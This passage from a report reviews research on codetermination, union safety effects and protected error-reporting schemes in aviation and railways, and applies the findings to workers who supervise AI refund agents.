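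The workshops were about the interface, so participants had no say over how many answers they received or how much time they had, though some groups proposed reminders to take breaks or stop after a certain time. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that no interface makes up for an unmanageable workload, and that people who oversee AI every day might have other needs.

The researchers also didn't test whether people would find more wrong marks with the new screens. A fair test would compare the new screens with ones that professional designers had made with the same time and money. The participants would need to be people who hadn't helped design either version, since pride in their own work might affect the result. The researchers would also have to know which marks were wrong, so that they could count how many people found with each version instead of asking which one they preferred.

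*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* covers many more jobs in less depth. The researchers asked 202 American workers what 171 tasks meant to them, and asked both those workers and 197 developers how an AI system that helped with the tasks should behave. Workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers put more emphasis on politeness, strictness and imagination. A refund worker who has only 30 seconds would presumably also prefer a short, specific reason, such as "photo doesn't match the order", to a courteous paragraph.

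Workers tended to associate the tasks most exposed to AI with happiness and a sense of agency. The researchers used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. Most findings about meaning held up in the human answers alone, but a link between exposure to AI and the need for creativity did not.

The survey measured what tasks meant to workers, which is only indirect evidence of which tasks they would want to keep. Other research it cites suggests that people prefer to keep work that involves judgement, coordination and dealing with other people, and mind less about giving up repetitive digital work. An agent that settled the interesting disputes and left a person to approve routine refunds would give people the opposite of what they prefer, and boredom would probably make that person a worse supervisor. But preferences alone are a poor guide to safety. The refund team might want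 to keep a task that the agent does better, or hand over a tedious check of bank details that catches most of the fraud.

### When participation stops at advice

A company can hold workshops, publicize them and then deploy the system it had already planned. Critics call this participation-washing, by analogy with greenwashing.

Kraft and Bansler explain that the researchers behind the Scandinavian projects already feared that union members in management's project groups would become "hostages" without real influence. They also argue that the projects hardly changed daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces. Employees often got involved only after management had made the important decisions. They lacked time and technical knowledge, and their unions had other priorities. Researchers gradually became less interested in power and more interested in making design sessions cooperative and fun.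 Bjerknes and Bratteteig are more sympathetic to the tradition, but they too write that participation becomes "a pleasant experiment" if an organisation is unwilling to introduce the changes.

One reply is that advice can be valuable even when managers are free to ignore it. The forum in British Columbia had no power to decide anything, yet it helped get a bad system replaced. But unlike a single workshop, it was backed by a contract, met for years and had its own surveys of staff, so managers couldn't stop inviting people after an awkward meeting.

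Ehn concludes instead that participation needs supporting rights and resources. After its investigation, the Örebro union demanded to negotiate a project's directives before work began and to approve the design methods. It also wanted the means to run its own parallel investigation, with the cost counted as part of the investment. For a refund agent, the budget would include paid hours for supervisors to test it and money for an adviser of their choice. Outsiders could also spot participation-washing simply by asking what the workers could have changed and when they first saw the plans.

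Participation on this scale is expensive. If six refund workers spent a fifth of their time on design, as staff at the British Columbia pilot office sometimes did, the shop would lose the work of more than one full-time employee. It could spend the same money on a seventh person to check refunds, and the design studies don't show which would stop more errors.

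## What codetermination laws changed in firms

The insurer in British Columbia consulted its staff because of a contract clause their union had negotiated. Codetermination laws give workers a say even when the employer doesn't want them to have one, so economists can compare firms covered by a law with similar firms that were not. Most of this research measures wages, investment, productivity and job stability. Very little of it measures safety, and the best-known studies did not examine how well workers catch a machine's mistakes.

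### What a board seat or a works council can block

A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the company, and the supervisory board appoints its members, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The supervisory board also takes part in decisions about large investments and outsourcing. Where workers hold a third of its seats, their members lose whenever the shareholders' side votes together. Votes are often unanimous, which could mean that worker members persuade the others or that they see no point in opposing a majority. According to the review by Jäger and colleagues, representatives in several countries told interviewers that managers had already made strategic decisions before presenting them.

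A works council deals with smaller matters but can block some decisions. If a German council objects to a dismissal as unwarranted, the employer must go to a labour court to override the objection. In the Netherlands, employers need worker representatives' approval for most changes to workplace rules, such as those on hours and leave. Austrian councils share decisions about disciplinary procedures and can force outside arbitration on a wider range of issues. Many other countries require employers only to inform and consult worker representatives before deciding.

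The table applies the German rules to the refund job.

| Decision | Worker members of the supervisory board | Works council |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an expensive agent | Vote, but can be outvoted | Gives its views |
| Recording how long each worker takes | Unlikely to hear of it | Shares the decision |
| Changing shifts to cover the queue | Unlikely to hear of it | Shares the decision |
| Dismissing a worker who approved a bad refund | Unlikely to hear of it | Can object and make the employer go to court |

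The two bodies often share members. A worker who sits on both can tell the council in good time that the company is thinking of buying an agent.

### A cut-off date in Germany

Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers at least a third of their supervisory board seats, however few people they employed. The government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, while the opposition, which controlled the upper house of parliament, wanted to keep it. In late May 1994 they agreed that existing corporations would keep their worker directors but small new ones would not have any. The cut-off was 10 August, the day after the law's publication, so two small companies founded a few weeks apart can still have different boards today.

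*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares stock corporations that incorporated in the two years before the cut-off with those that incorporated in the two years after it. Founders had little time to choose their dates to avoid worker directors, which would have biased the comparison, and the number of new corporations did not jump after 10 August. Older companies could not escape the rule by re-incorporating. The reform changed who sat on boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9 percent of the seats in those founded before 1994 and 3.0 percent in those founded later.

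Older companies might still differ from newer ones because they started in a different economy. To allow for this, the researchers also looked at limited liability companies (LLCs), whose rules did not change in 1994:

effect of board seats = (older stock corporations − newer stock corporations) − (older LLCs − newer LLCs)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that older stock corporations pay €103 a day and newer ones €100, while older LLCs pay €92 and newer ones €90. Of the €3 gap between older and newer stock corporations, €2 would then reflect when the companies started and €1 would reflect the board seats.

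Board seats for workers had no detectable effect on pay. The main estimates rule out an increase of more than about 4 percent, well below the 10 to 20 percent extra that unionised jobs in America typically pay. Companies with worker directors did not invest less, either. They had more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per employee, although the estimated difference is implausibly large and very uncertain. Its direction is the opposite of what the economists Jensen and Meckling predicted in 1979. They expected workers who shared control to begin "eating it up", meaning that they would turn the firm's assets into pay until investors stayed away.

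Most of these companies were small, and both groups can have works councils and unions. Comparing the groups therefore shows what a minority of board seats adds to Germany's other forms of worker representation, but not what a works council does.

### A size threshold in Finland

Finland's law came closer to giving workers a voice without power. From 1991, employees of firms with at least 150 workers had a right to representation and could negotiate its form with their employer. If they failed to agree, workers could fill a fifth of the seats on a board or in the management group, whichever the firm chose. Even then, representatives had no part in choosing managers or setting their pay, or in decisions about wages and strikes. In a 1992 survey, most firms with representatives had put them in the management group, where they almost never had a vote.

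*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149, before and after the law. It used 1988 sizes because firms could later have shrunk to avoid the law. The two groups had followed similar paths before 1991. The comparison probably understates the effect of representation, since some firms later crossed the threshold, about a fifth of the firms just above it had no representatives and planned none, and others had appointed them before the law. Adjusting for firms that crossed the threshold roughly doubled the estimated productivity gain.

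The table compares the main estimates from the two countries. "Layoffs" are moves from a job into no job, and "quits" are moves straight to another employer.

| Outcome | Germany: a third of board seats | Finland: right to representation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, adjusted for who works at the firm | 0.4 to 2.3 percent higher, could be zero | 1.6 percent higher, borderline |
| Output per worker | 2 to 8 percent higher, could be zero | About 6.7 percent higher |
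| Fixed assets per worker | 56 to 80 percent higher, very uncertain | Higher, but not clearly |
| Workers leaving | No effect on total turnover | Layoffs 2.2 percentage points lower each year, no clear change in quits |
| Health | Not measured | No change in long sick leave |

The fall in layoffs is the most reliable of the Finnish results. It was still clearly significant after Harju and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, but they don't list the productivity gain among the effects that remained significant. The lack of an effect on quits is weaker evidence than it seems, because Finland was in a deep recession. Unemployment rose from 3.5 to about 16.5 percent, and people seldom leave a job when they can't find another.

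Harju and colleagues think that representatives raised productivity, despite having so little power, by passing information between employees and managers. Hardly any of the 111 Finnish representatives they surveyed in 2020 believed they could affect strategic decisions. "We can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided," one said. Others described carrying employees' ideas to managers who felt cut off from the staff. Workers who supervise AI agents could pass on what they notice in the same way. However, only a fifth of the representatives the researchers contacted replied, and they were describing the job more than 20 years after the productivity figures end.

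Output per worker is also a poor guide to whether an agent treats people properly. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses a $180 refund keeps the money, so its measured output per worker may rise. The Finnish study's only measure of health and safety was the share of workers who took more than ten working days of sick leave, which counts long illnesses as well as accidents. It would miss a minor injury such as a cut hand, and it doesn't measure harm to customers.

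A later Finnish reform extended weaker shop-floor representation to firms with 20 to 30 employees in 2008. Its effects were limited.

### Why the effects are small

Other research also points to small effects on average. Jäger and colleagues cite a survey of 30 studies on worker board seats and firm performance in Germany, in which 10 found a benefit, 11 no effect and 9 a loss. Newer research on German works councils generally links them with higher productivity, higher profits and fewer workers leaving. But it compares workplaces where employees chose to set up a council with workplaces where they didn't, so the councils may not be the cause.

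Comparing firms within a country would miss any effect that spread to all of them, for instance if companies without worker representatives copied those that had them. So Jäger and colleagues examined ten reforms in eight European countries since 1960. They compared each reforming country with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had followed a similar path before the reform. They found no clear change in wage growth, the share of income going to workers, productivity growth, investment or inequality in the ten years after a reform. Strikes remained about as common or became slightly more common. These estimates are much less precise than the ones for firms. Many of the reforms also came with other new laws or extended rights that workers partly had already, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*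 that recent research on a 2015 French law reached similar results, even though French labour relations are much more hostile than German or Finnish ones.

The review suggests three explanations, which lead to different expectations for agent supervisors. One is that the laws give workers little real authority. In a 2019 survey, just under half of managers at European workplaces with representatives said the representatives had a moderate or great influence on working conditions. In Finland, 15 percent of board-level representatives thought they could affect wages, and fewer than 5 percent thought they could affect strategy. Also, only about half of the firms whose workers are entitled to codetermination have it, and Finnish workers without it most often said their employer had opposed it.

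If lack of authority is the reason, another advisory seat would do little for agent supervisors, and a right of consent might do much more. Its effect would also depend on which decisions it covered. Representatives have the most influence over working conditions, such as timers and staffing levels. An agent's permissions can matter more for safety, but they are closer to business decisions, over which representatives have very little influence.

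Alternatively, formal rights may add little because European managers already listen. In the same survey, about 65 percent of managers at workplaces without representatives said that employees had a moderate or great influence on working conditions. Managers may overstate this influence, and those who deal with elected representatives may have a stricter idea of what counts. But if the explanation is right, formal rights should matter little to software developers who already decide how they supervise coding agents, and much more to refund workers whose manager has never asked for their views. The safety committees in Bangladesh seem to have achieved least where managers seldom met their workers, which is a reason to doubt that refund workers would benefit more, since the people who most need a formal right may also find it hardest to use.

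The last explanation is that unions, industry-wide agreements and strict labour laws, which are common in the countries with codetermination, might already solve the problems that worker representatives would otherwise take up. If so, a supervisors' council should achieve more in the United States, where such protections are weaker. The evidence on pay is against this explanation, since German board seats did not raise wages even in industries where fewer firms follow collective agreements.

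Unions may help make worker representation work. They organise the elections, supply many of the candidates and object when managers lose interest. Scattered American experiments with worker participation died out when managers tired of them and no union pushed back. A council of workers who supervise AI agents in a non-union call centre could easily die out for the same reason. Relations between managers and worker representatives also seem to matter. Foreign-owned firms in Germany get on less well with their works councils than German-owned firms do, and councils are linked to higher productivity only in the German-owned firms, although the same law covers both.

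### Robots, digital tools and jobs

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. About 7 percent used robots, and 45 percent used software that analyses data to improve production or services. After allowing for size, industry, country and other differences, workplaces with employee representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use the software. Critics expect the opposite, that representation will keep new technology out by making it less profitable or delaying it with consultations. These findings are correlations, and a well-run company might both welcome new technology and get on with a union.

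Belloc and colleagues estimated the causal effect of worker representation in Italy, where workers can set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. A firm with 16 employees is otherwise much like one with 15, so a sudden difference at the threshold probably comes from the law. Representation had no clear effect on buying robots, but it increased investment in advanced digital tools by about 6 percentage points. It was also associated with more training and more changes to production processes, and they found no change in hiring or departures. The result for digital tools varies with the statistical method and applies only to very small firms.

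Evidence from Germany is more mixed. Belloc and colleagues mention earlier research that found plants with works councils used fewer digital technologies, except where many jobs were physically demanding. Councils may have welcomed machines that took over unpleasant work and been warier of others. In *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, Stettes analysed a 2022 company survey and found no evidence that firms with worker representation were more active in digitalising their processes. In the survey, 56 percent of companies said that such changes often led to conflict at work. Works councils reduced this conflict only under certain conditions.

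None of these surveys covered AI agents. The most similar technology they included is software that analyses data, and a person usually acts on the results.

In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied what happens to workers after robots arrive, following 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants. They paired each worker in a plant that installed its first robots between 2015 and 2018 with a similar worker in a plant that had none. In each pair, either both plants had a works council or neither did. This let the researchers compare the effect of robots in plants with and without works councils.

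In plants with a council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay if the plant installed robots than if it didn't, but there was no such gain in plants without a council. Workers aged 55 or over benefited most. A council increased their chance of having a job anywhere by about 2 percentage points, while younger workers who left soon found new jobs. Plants with councils also bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. They already trained a larger share of their workers, and this lead grew from about 5 percentage points to about 15 around the time the robots arrived.

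The councils made a difference only where replacement workers were easy to find, because employers who had difficulty hiring kept their experienced staff anyway. Most companies could probably replace a refund worker fairly quickly, so she is more like the workers whom councils protected. The study did not test whether keeping such workers also improves supervision, but it could, because someone who handled refunds before the agent did knows what a correct decision looks like.

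These estimates are more convincing than a simple comparison of plants with and without councils, because the researchers matched each worker with a closely similar one and allowed for changes in plant size and other investments. But employees, rather than a law or lottery, decided which plants had councils, and they set them up more often in large and productive plants. Something else about the plants with councils, such as patient owners, could explain why they kept and trained people.

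Peetz, in *The high road, the low road*, uses older German research on robots to argue that workers should have a say in how employers introduce AI. As he describes it, that research found that workers more exposed to robots were more likely to keep their jobs in German manufacturing, where works councils are common. This is weak evidence about the councils themselves, and the comparison by Findeisen and colleagues supports his case better. Robots and AI may also affect jobs differently. Plants that adopt robots typically take on more staff, which makes it easier for a council to save jobs. But Peetz cites a survey in four countries in which managers at 26 percent of firms expected AI to reduce employment, while managers at only 11 percent expected AI to increase it.

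### The fear of blocked innovation

If codetermination were a heavy burden, firms would try to avoid it, but researchers have found no sign that firms in Germany, Norway and Finland stay below the size thresholds that trigger it. In France, by contrast, many firms stay just below a threshold that triggers several costly labour rules at once. Managers with experience of worker representatives are also less worried about them than critics are. In a Dutch survey cited by Jäger and colleagues, about 80 percent of managers thought shop-floor representation made no difference to efficiency and innovation, and 10 to 15 percent thought it did harm. Among German executives, 71 percent opposed abolishing the rule that gives workers a minority of board seats. They were less favourable to equal representation, and employers' associations officially oppose all compulsory board seats for workers.

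This evidence makes it unlikely that the usual forms of codetermination seriously harm investment or the use of new technology. The evidence on innovation itself is weaker, and Jäger and Schoefer still consider that question open. High investment doesn't necessarily mean innovation, because a company can spend heavily on machines that its competitors have used for years. Most of the laws gave workers no veto over technology, so evidence from them can't show what would happen if workers who supervise AI agents had one.

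The results also give little support to the hope that worker representatives will slow down reckless uses of AI. In most comparisons, firms with representatives adopted new technology about as readily as other firms, or slightly more so. The studies measure investment by the year or record only once whether a workplace uses a technology, so they would not detect a six-week delay, whether a council had held up an urgent repair or kept a faulty agent away from customers until somebody fixed it.

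## Worker representation, accidents and error reporting

Studies of codetermination rarely measure accidents, while studies of American unions often do but rely on accident reports. Representation may both prevent accidents and make workers more willing to report them, which would push the recorded total in opposite directions. The safety committees in Bangladesh may have had both effects, since recorded injuries rose while visits to the factory clinics fell.

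### Severe and minor injuries in coal mines

Most studies of American coal mines in the 1970s and 1980s found either no difference in safety between union and nonunion mines or more injuries in the union mines. This was puzzling, because the United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union, had unusually strong safety rights. Its committees inspected mines themselves and accompanied government inspectors. The union's contract with mine operators also allowed the committees to shut down a dangerous section of a mine in extreme cases. The equivalent for a refund team would be the right to switch off the agent without asking a manager.

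Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, returned to the question with data on 2,645 underground mines from 1993 to 2010. She grouped injuries by how easily they go unreported. Mine operators can hardly hide a death. With a doctor's help, she also identified "traumatic" injuries, such as fractures, amputations, burns and cuts, which are visible and plainly happened at work. Other injuries, including those from repetitive motion, are harder to verify, so whether they are recorded depends more on a mine's reporting habits. Compared with nonunion mines, union mines looked best on deaths, somewhat less good on traumatic injuries and worst on the rest, as would be expected if nonunion mines underreport.

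| Type of injury | Union mines compared with nonunion mines | The same, with confidential data on each mine |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 65 percent fewer | 58 percent fewer, borderline |
| Traumatic injuries | 24 percent fewer | 31 percent fewer |
| All injuries | 15 percent more | 5 percent more, could be zero |
| Nontraumatic injuries | 35 percent more | 26 percent more |

The main estimates adjust for differences between mines in size, age, productivity, past injuries and past penalties. The confidential data add details such as the thickness of the coal beds, but only from 1998. The estimated reduction in deaths is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 83 percent, because only 353 miners died in the whole period, 75 of them in union mines.

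These figures also give a rough idea of how much reporting might have differed. If unions prevented nontraumatic injuries as effectively as traumatic ones, and every mine recorded all its traumatic injuries, then union mines recorded about 1.8 times as large a share of their nontraumatic injuries as nonunion mines did (1.35 divided by 0.765). With a gap that wide, a researcher who looked only at total injuries would have ranked the safer mines as more dangerous.

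The benefit was concentrated in large mines. In the smallest quarter of mines, unions made no clear difference to traumatic injuries, perhaps because a small workforce struggles to run an active committee and send someone on every inspection. The benefit also grew over time, from a small and uncertain reduction in traumatic injuries between 1993 and 1998 to a reduction of about a third after that. Morantz thinks the most likely reason is that the union had spent years training committee members. One of its officials told her that "it can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture". A company that set up a council for its refund team in spring would learn little by judging it that autumn.

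Union mines may have been safer for other reasons. Morantz had no data on the age, experience or pay of each mine's workers. Most researchers believe that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would hide part of a union's benefit, but the companies that spend least on safety could also be the best at keeping unions out. In the 164 mines that gained or lost a union, deaths were about 62 percent lower in union years. Traumatic injuries were only 10 percent lower, which could be chance, and the version of the analysis that used confidential data showed no reduction. Morantz gives this comparison little weight because more than half of these mines went through a major upheaval, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production, at about the time they gained or lost the union. Her objection is reasonable, but setting the comparison aside means that the evidence that unions reduce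 traumatic injuries comes from comparing different mines.

### Unions that barely won

American workers usually gain a union by voting for one. Workplaces where the union won by a few votes should resemble those where it lost by a few, so comparing them removes much of the distortion from existing differences between workplaces that unionise and those that don't. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) makes this comparison using accident rates from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety law. A union victory had no detectable effect on the average rate. Rates did fall at the lower end of the range, below two cases a year per 100 full-time workers, most clearly in manufacturing and where the union represented more people. Results for workplaces with high accident rates were inconclusive.

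This may be consistent with the findings from coal mines. OSHA's accident rates come from records that employers keep, so an unchanged average could mean that safety did not change, or that better reporting cancelled out a real improvement. Morantz would have found no benefit either if she had counted only total injuries. A newly elected union is also much weaker than the miners' union was. An earlier working paper, *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2017), matched elections in manufacturing with the notices that unions and employers file when they negotiate a contract. Only 39 percent of the workplaces where the union won had such a notice in the election year, and 33 percent had one the following year.

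The working paper used a different method, following manufacturing plants for years before and after union elections, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Injuries serious enough to keep people off work or change their duties fell from 8.8 per 100 full-time workers in the election year to 5.7 five years later where the union won, and from 8.1 to 5.5 where it lost. Li and colleagues suggested that the election itself had frightened employers into improving safety, whoever won. If so, which is possible, employers respond to the threat of representation as well as to representation itself. But the paper did not compare these plants with plants that held no election, so a general decline in factory injuries could also explain the results. Workers who had just lost a vote might also have become more afraid to report injuries.

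Unions seem to have a clearer effect on enforcement. Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, compared workplaces where unions narrowly won elections with those where they narrowly lost, using elections since 1985. Where unions won, OSHA inspected more often, labour representatives attended a larger share of inspections, and inspectors cited more violations and imposed higher penalties. The effect on deaths is unknown. Sojourner (2014), in *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety*, concluded that either unions make little difference to deaths or the data were too noisy to show an effect.

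The enforcement results suggest that representatives of workers who supervise AI agents could help an outside auditor find problems, for instance by showing the auditor which refunds worry the team. But no agency inspects refund queues the way OSHA inspects factories, so a supervisors' council would need to negotiate the audit as well as the right to attend it.

### Nursing home residents

A refund worker who reports an error mostly protects customers, whereas a miner who reports a loose roof may save his own life. Evidence about the people workers look after is therefore more relevant to refund work than evidence about workers' own safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several researchers studied whether residents of American nursing homes were safer where the staff had a union.

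Adam Dean and colleagues found that nursing homes with unionised staff had a 30 percent lower COVID-19 death rate and were 13.8 percent more likely to have N95 masks, according to George Washington University's *Unionized Nursing Homes Had Fewer COVID-19 Deaths, New Study Finds* (2020). Their later, larger study covered more than 14,000 homes across the continental United States from June 2020 to March 2021. George Washington University's *Unionized Nursing Homes Experienced Lower COVID-19 Resident Mortality and Worker Infection Rates* (2022) reports that residents' death rates were 10.8 percent lower in union homes and workers' infection rates were 6.8 percent lower. The team estimated that unionising every home could have prevented as many as 8,000 residents' deaths.

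Olson, Rajgopal and Bai (2022) disagreed in *Comparison of resident COVID-19 mortality between unionized and nonunionized private nursing homes*. By April 2022, residents' deaths from COVID-19 equalled 10.2 percent of occupied beds in the median union home and 10.7 percent in the median nonunion home, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After they adjusted for residents' age, staffing, ownership and county, the difference was only 0.18 percentage points.

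The dispute is partly about what makes a home unionised. Dean's team used membership data from the Service Employees International Union. Olson and colleagues object that this counts a home as unionised even if it has one unionised janitor and no contract, where the union has no power to change anything. They instead counted homes whose employers or unions had filed bargaining notices, which is a closer measure of formal voice. But they had to match the notices to homes by name and left out uncertain matches. This gave them 1,293 union homes, or 9 percent of the total, compared with about 17 percent in the Dean team's analysis of worker infections. Either method could put many homes in the wrong group, which would make a real difference between union and non-union homes look smaller.

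The disagreement is also less sharp than the headlines suggest. The p-value that Olson and colleagues report implies a range from about 1.3 percentage points fewer deaths in union homes to 0.9 points more. The 10.8 percent reduction that Dean's team found, applied to the median in Olson's data, would be about 1.2 points, just inside that range. So Olson's data don't confirm a benefit, but they don't quite rule out one of that size.

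Differences in testing can distort infection counts, just as differences in reporting can distort accident counts. The Department of Labor's review, *Resident mortality and worker infection rates from COVID-19*, gave the finding on worker infections a low rating for causal evidence because the study didn't account for how often homes tested people. If union homes tested more, they would have detected more infections among equally healthy staff, and the study would have understated their advantage. Union homes may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

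In the same industry, unions appear to have a strong effect on whether employers report injuries and illnesses. All American nursing homes must send OSHA this data for their workers, but only 40 percent complied between 2016 and 2021. In *The Effect Of Labor Unions On Nursing Home Compliance*, Dean, McCallum and colleagues (2023) compared changes over time in homes that unionised and homes that didn't. Two years after unionising, homes were 31.1 percentage points more likely than nonunion homes to send in their data. The researchers warned that OSHA may have no figures from some of the most dangerous workplaces in the country (Medical Xpress, 2023). A rule requiring companies to disclose their AI agents' errors could go wrong in the same way if the worst companies didn't report, because the conscientious ones would then appear to have the most errors.

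### More errors in better-led hospital units

The researcher Amy Edmondson found more medication errors in hospital units with good leadership and good relationships, though she had expected fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper, which covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors or near misses per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their unit. Investigators had found more errors in units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match.

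The pattern remained after Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, in case the better managers had sicker ones. It did not appear for bad drug reactions that no one could have prevented, although sicker patients or more diligent investigators would probably have increased those too. She concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors.

Two further findings support Edmondson. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey answers nor the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. Apart from one unit, the ranking closely followed the error rates. The nurse manager of the most open unit called a "nonpunitive environment" essential. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial". Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators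 had learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the coaching rating, while errors that also showed up in patients' charts correlated at only 0.31.

With eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Edmondson also accepts that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the paper doesn't show whether open units were safer. It does show that a manager could go badly wrong by ranking teams on their error counts. A shop that gave a bonus to the refund team with the fewest reported errors might be rewarding that team for not reporting its errors.

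The nurses' openness depended on their managers rather than on any right, so a new manager could have ended it within weeks. Unions and regulators in aviation and the railways have tried to make that kind of openness last by writing protections for it into agreements.

### How protected reporting works in aviation and on the railways

American airline employees can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, through the Aviation Safety Action Program. At the time of a study published in May 2000, the program was still limited to pilots at one airline, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. The FAA regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so a pilot who admits a mistake has reason to fear the regulator as well as her employer.

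Each airline's programme begins with a written agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a union. A pilot who climbed to the wrong altitude, for example, sends in a report, which goes to an event review committee. The American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Airline Safety Event Review Committees* explains that the committee includes the airline, the FAA and a third party, typically the union. The committee decides whether the report qualifies, what caused the problem and what should change. If it accepts the report, the FAA doesn't seek a penalty for the mistake and the airline doesn't use the report to discipline the pilot. The programme excludes crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

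The committee decides by consensus, which the FAA's *AC 120-66B* (2002) defined as the voluntary agreement of all its representatives. If they can't agree on how to handle a report that involves an apparent violation, or a question about a worker's qualifications or medical fitness, the FAA's representative decides. The union member therefore has no general veto and shares only in decisions about how reports are handled, while managers still decide other matters, such as how many pilots the airline employs.

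Several later changes concern reports that don't clearly meet the rules. The FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information* describes a 2018 law under which a voluntary report counts as valid unless there is a reason to reject it, so the worker doesn't have to prove she deserves protection. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) lets the committee decide how much a report's lateness should matter. An FAA (2018) notice lets the regulator skip some meetings, which may speed up routine cases but leaves the airline and the union to settle them.

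Air traffic controllers have their own version. The FAA itself employs them, so their union sits on the committee with FAA managers and the separate FAA office that oversees air traffic safety. This is a useful precedent for a company that would have to act as both employer and judge.

The railway version, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, collects reports of close calls, which are unsafe events or conditions that could have led to something worse. It received its first reports in February 2007, from one of four railways in a pilot run by the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety. According to the agency's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, employees send their reports to a neutral third party, which removes identifying details before passing the reports to the railway's peer review team. The team, which includes managers, labour representatives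 and the regulator, works out why the event happened and recommends corrections. The railway then tracks what changed and tells employees the result.

NASA now acts as the third party. Workers who report are exempt from discipline by their employer and enforcement by the regulator, on conditions that the regulator, the railway and labour representatives write for each site. According to a presentation by Reilly (2017), the system doesn't accept reports of wilful acts, injuries, accidents that railways must already report to the regulator, or events that a manager saw. It is meant for events that the railway and the regulator would otherwise never learn about.

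| | Airline programme | Railway system |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Airline, FAA and usually a union | Railway, Federal Railroad Administration and labour representatives |
| Who receives the report | The airline's programme manager | NASA, which removes identifying details |
| Who reviews it | Airline, FAA and usually the union, by consensus if possible | Managers, labour representatives and the regulator |
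| What the worker is shielded from | Airline discipline and FAA penalties | Railway discipline and the regulator's enforcement |
| What it excludes | Crimes, drugs and alcohol, falsification, intentional disregard for safety | Wilful acts, injuries, reportable accidents, events a manager saw |

A railway worker who leaves a track switch in the wrong position can safely report the mistake if she notices it before a train arrives, but not if it causes a derailment. This distinction preserves the accountability that the public demands after an accident, but it also means that the worker's protection can depend on luck.

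### Whether accidents fell

The railway reporting system is easier to evaluate than most such schemes because it doesn't take reports of the accidents that researchers use to judge it. An increase in confidential reports therefore can't inflate the number of derailments, and railways can't easily hide derailments.

The Federal Railroad Administration reported fewer derailments at one of its pilot sites halfway through the project. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* covers a later study at one of the four railways, where derailments fell by about 15 percent. In a survey of employees there, all nine aspects of safety culture the researchers tracked had improved. They concluded that the reporting system's benefits would justify its cost at every railway.

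One railway's experience can't support that conclusion. Derailments might have fallen because the company repaired its track, changed its traffic or replaced old equipment. If managers had joined the project after an unusually bad spell, the number would probably have dropped anyway. The pilot railways also had managers and unions willing to work together, and such companies may improve without a reporting system. A stronger study would have introduced the system at randomly chosen sites and compared them with sites still waiting for it.

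More recent evaluations have focused on how the system runs. Between September 2022 and June 2024, the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a federal research organisation, examined the system's processes, outcomes and sustainability. It found both strengths and weaknesses, according to Vantuono's *FRA C3RS Strengths, Weaknesses Identified*. Volpe then studied a new pilot at one of the largest freight railways. For the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), it reviewed documents and gathered information from safety managers and peer review team members to help them improve the pilot. Such evaluations can show that a team meets too rarely or has a backlog, but not whether fewer trains derail.

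These evaluations also do not isolate the unions' contribution, because they assess confidentiality, protection from punishment and joint review as a package. An employer could offer confidentiality and protection without giving workers any part in the reviews. Testing whether joint review makes workers trust the protection more would require comparing protected schemes with and without worker representatives.

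A before-and-after comparison would be even less reliable for AI agents. Suppose a shop's agent makes 40 harmful errors a month and a reporting scheme would reduce them by 15 percent, to 34. Because monthly errors vary by chance, the shop would need about 16 months of data from before the scheme began and 16 from after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. During that time it would probably replace the agent's underlying model more than once, and each new version could change the number of errors by more than 15 percent. The shop could measure the scheme's effect much sooner by starting it with a few randomly chosen teams while every team used the same version of the model.

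### A scheme for agent supervisors

Copying the railway rules word for word would leave agent supervisors with almost no protection. A railway close call is an event that managers didn't see, but the software that runs an agent can log every action and approval, so the employer could argue that it already knew about any error a worker reported. An agreement would have to say that the company knows of an error only when a person has identified it as one, so that an unread log entry doesn't count.

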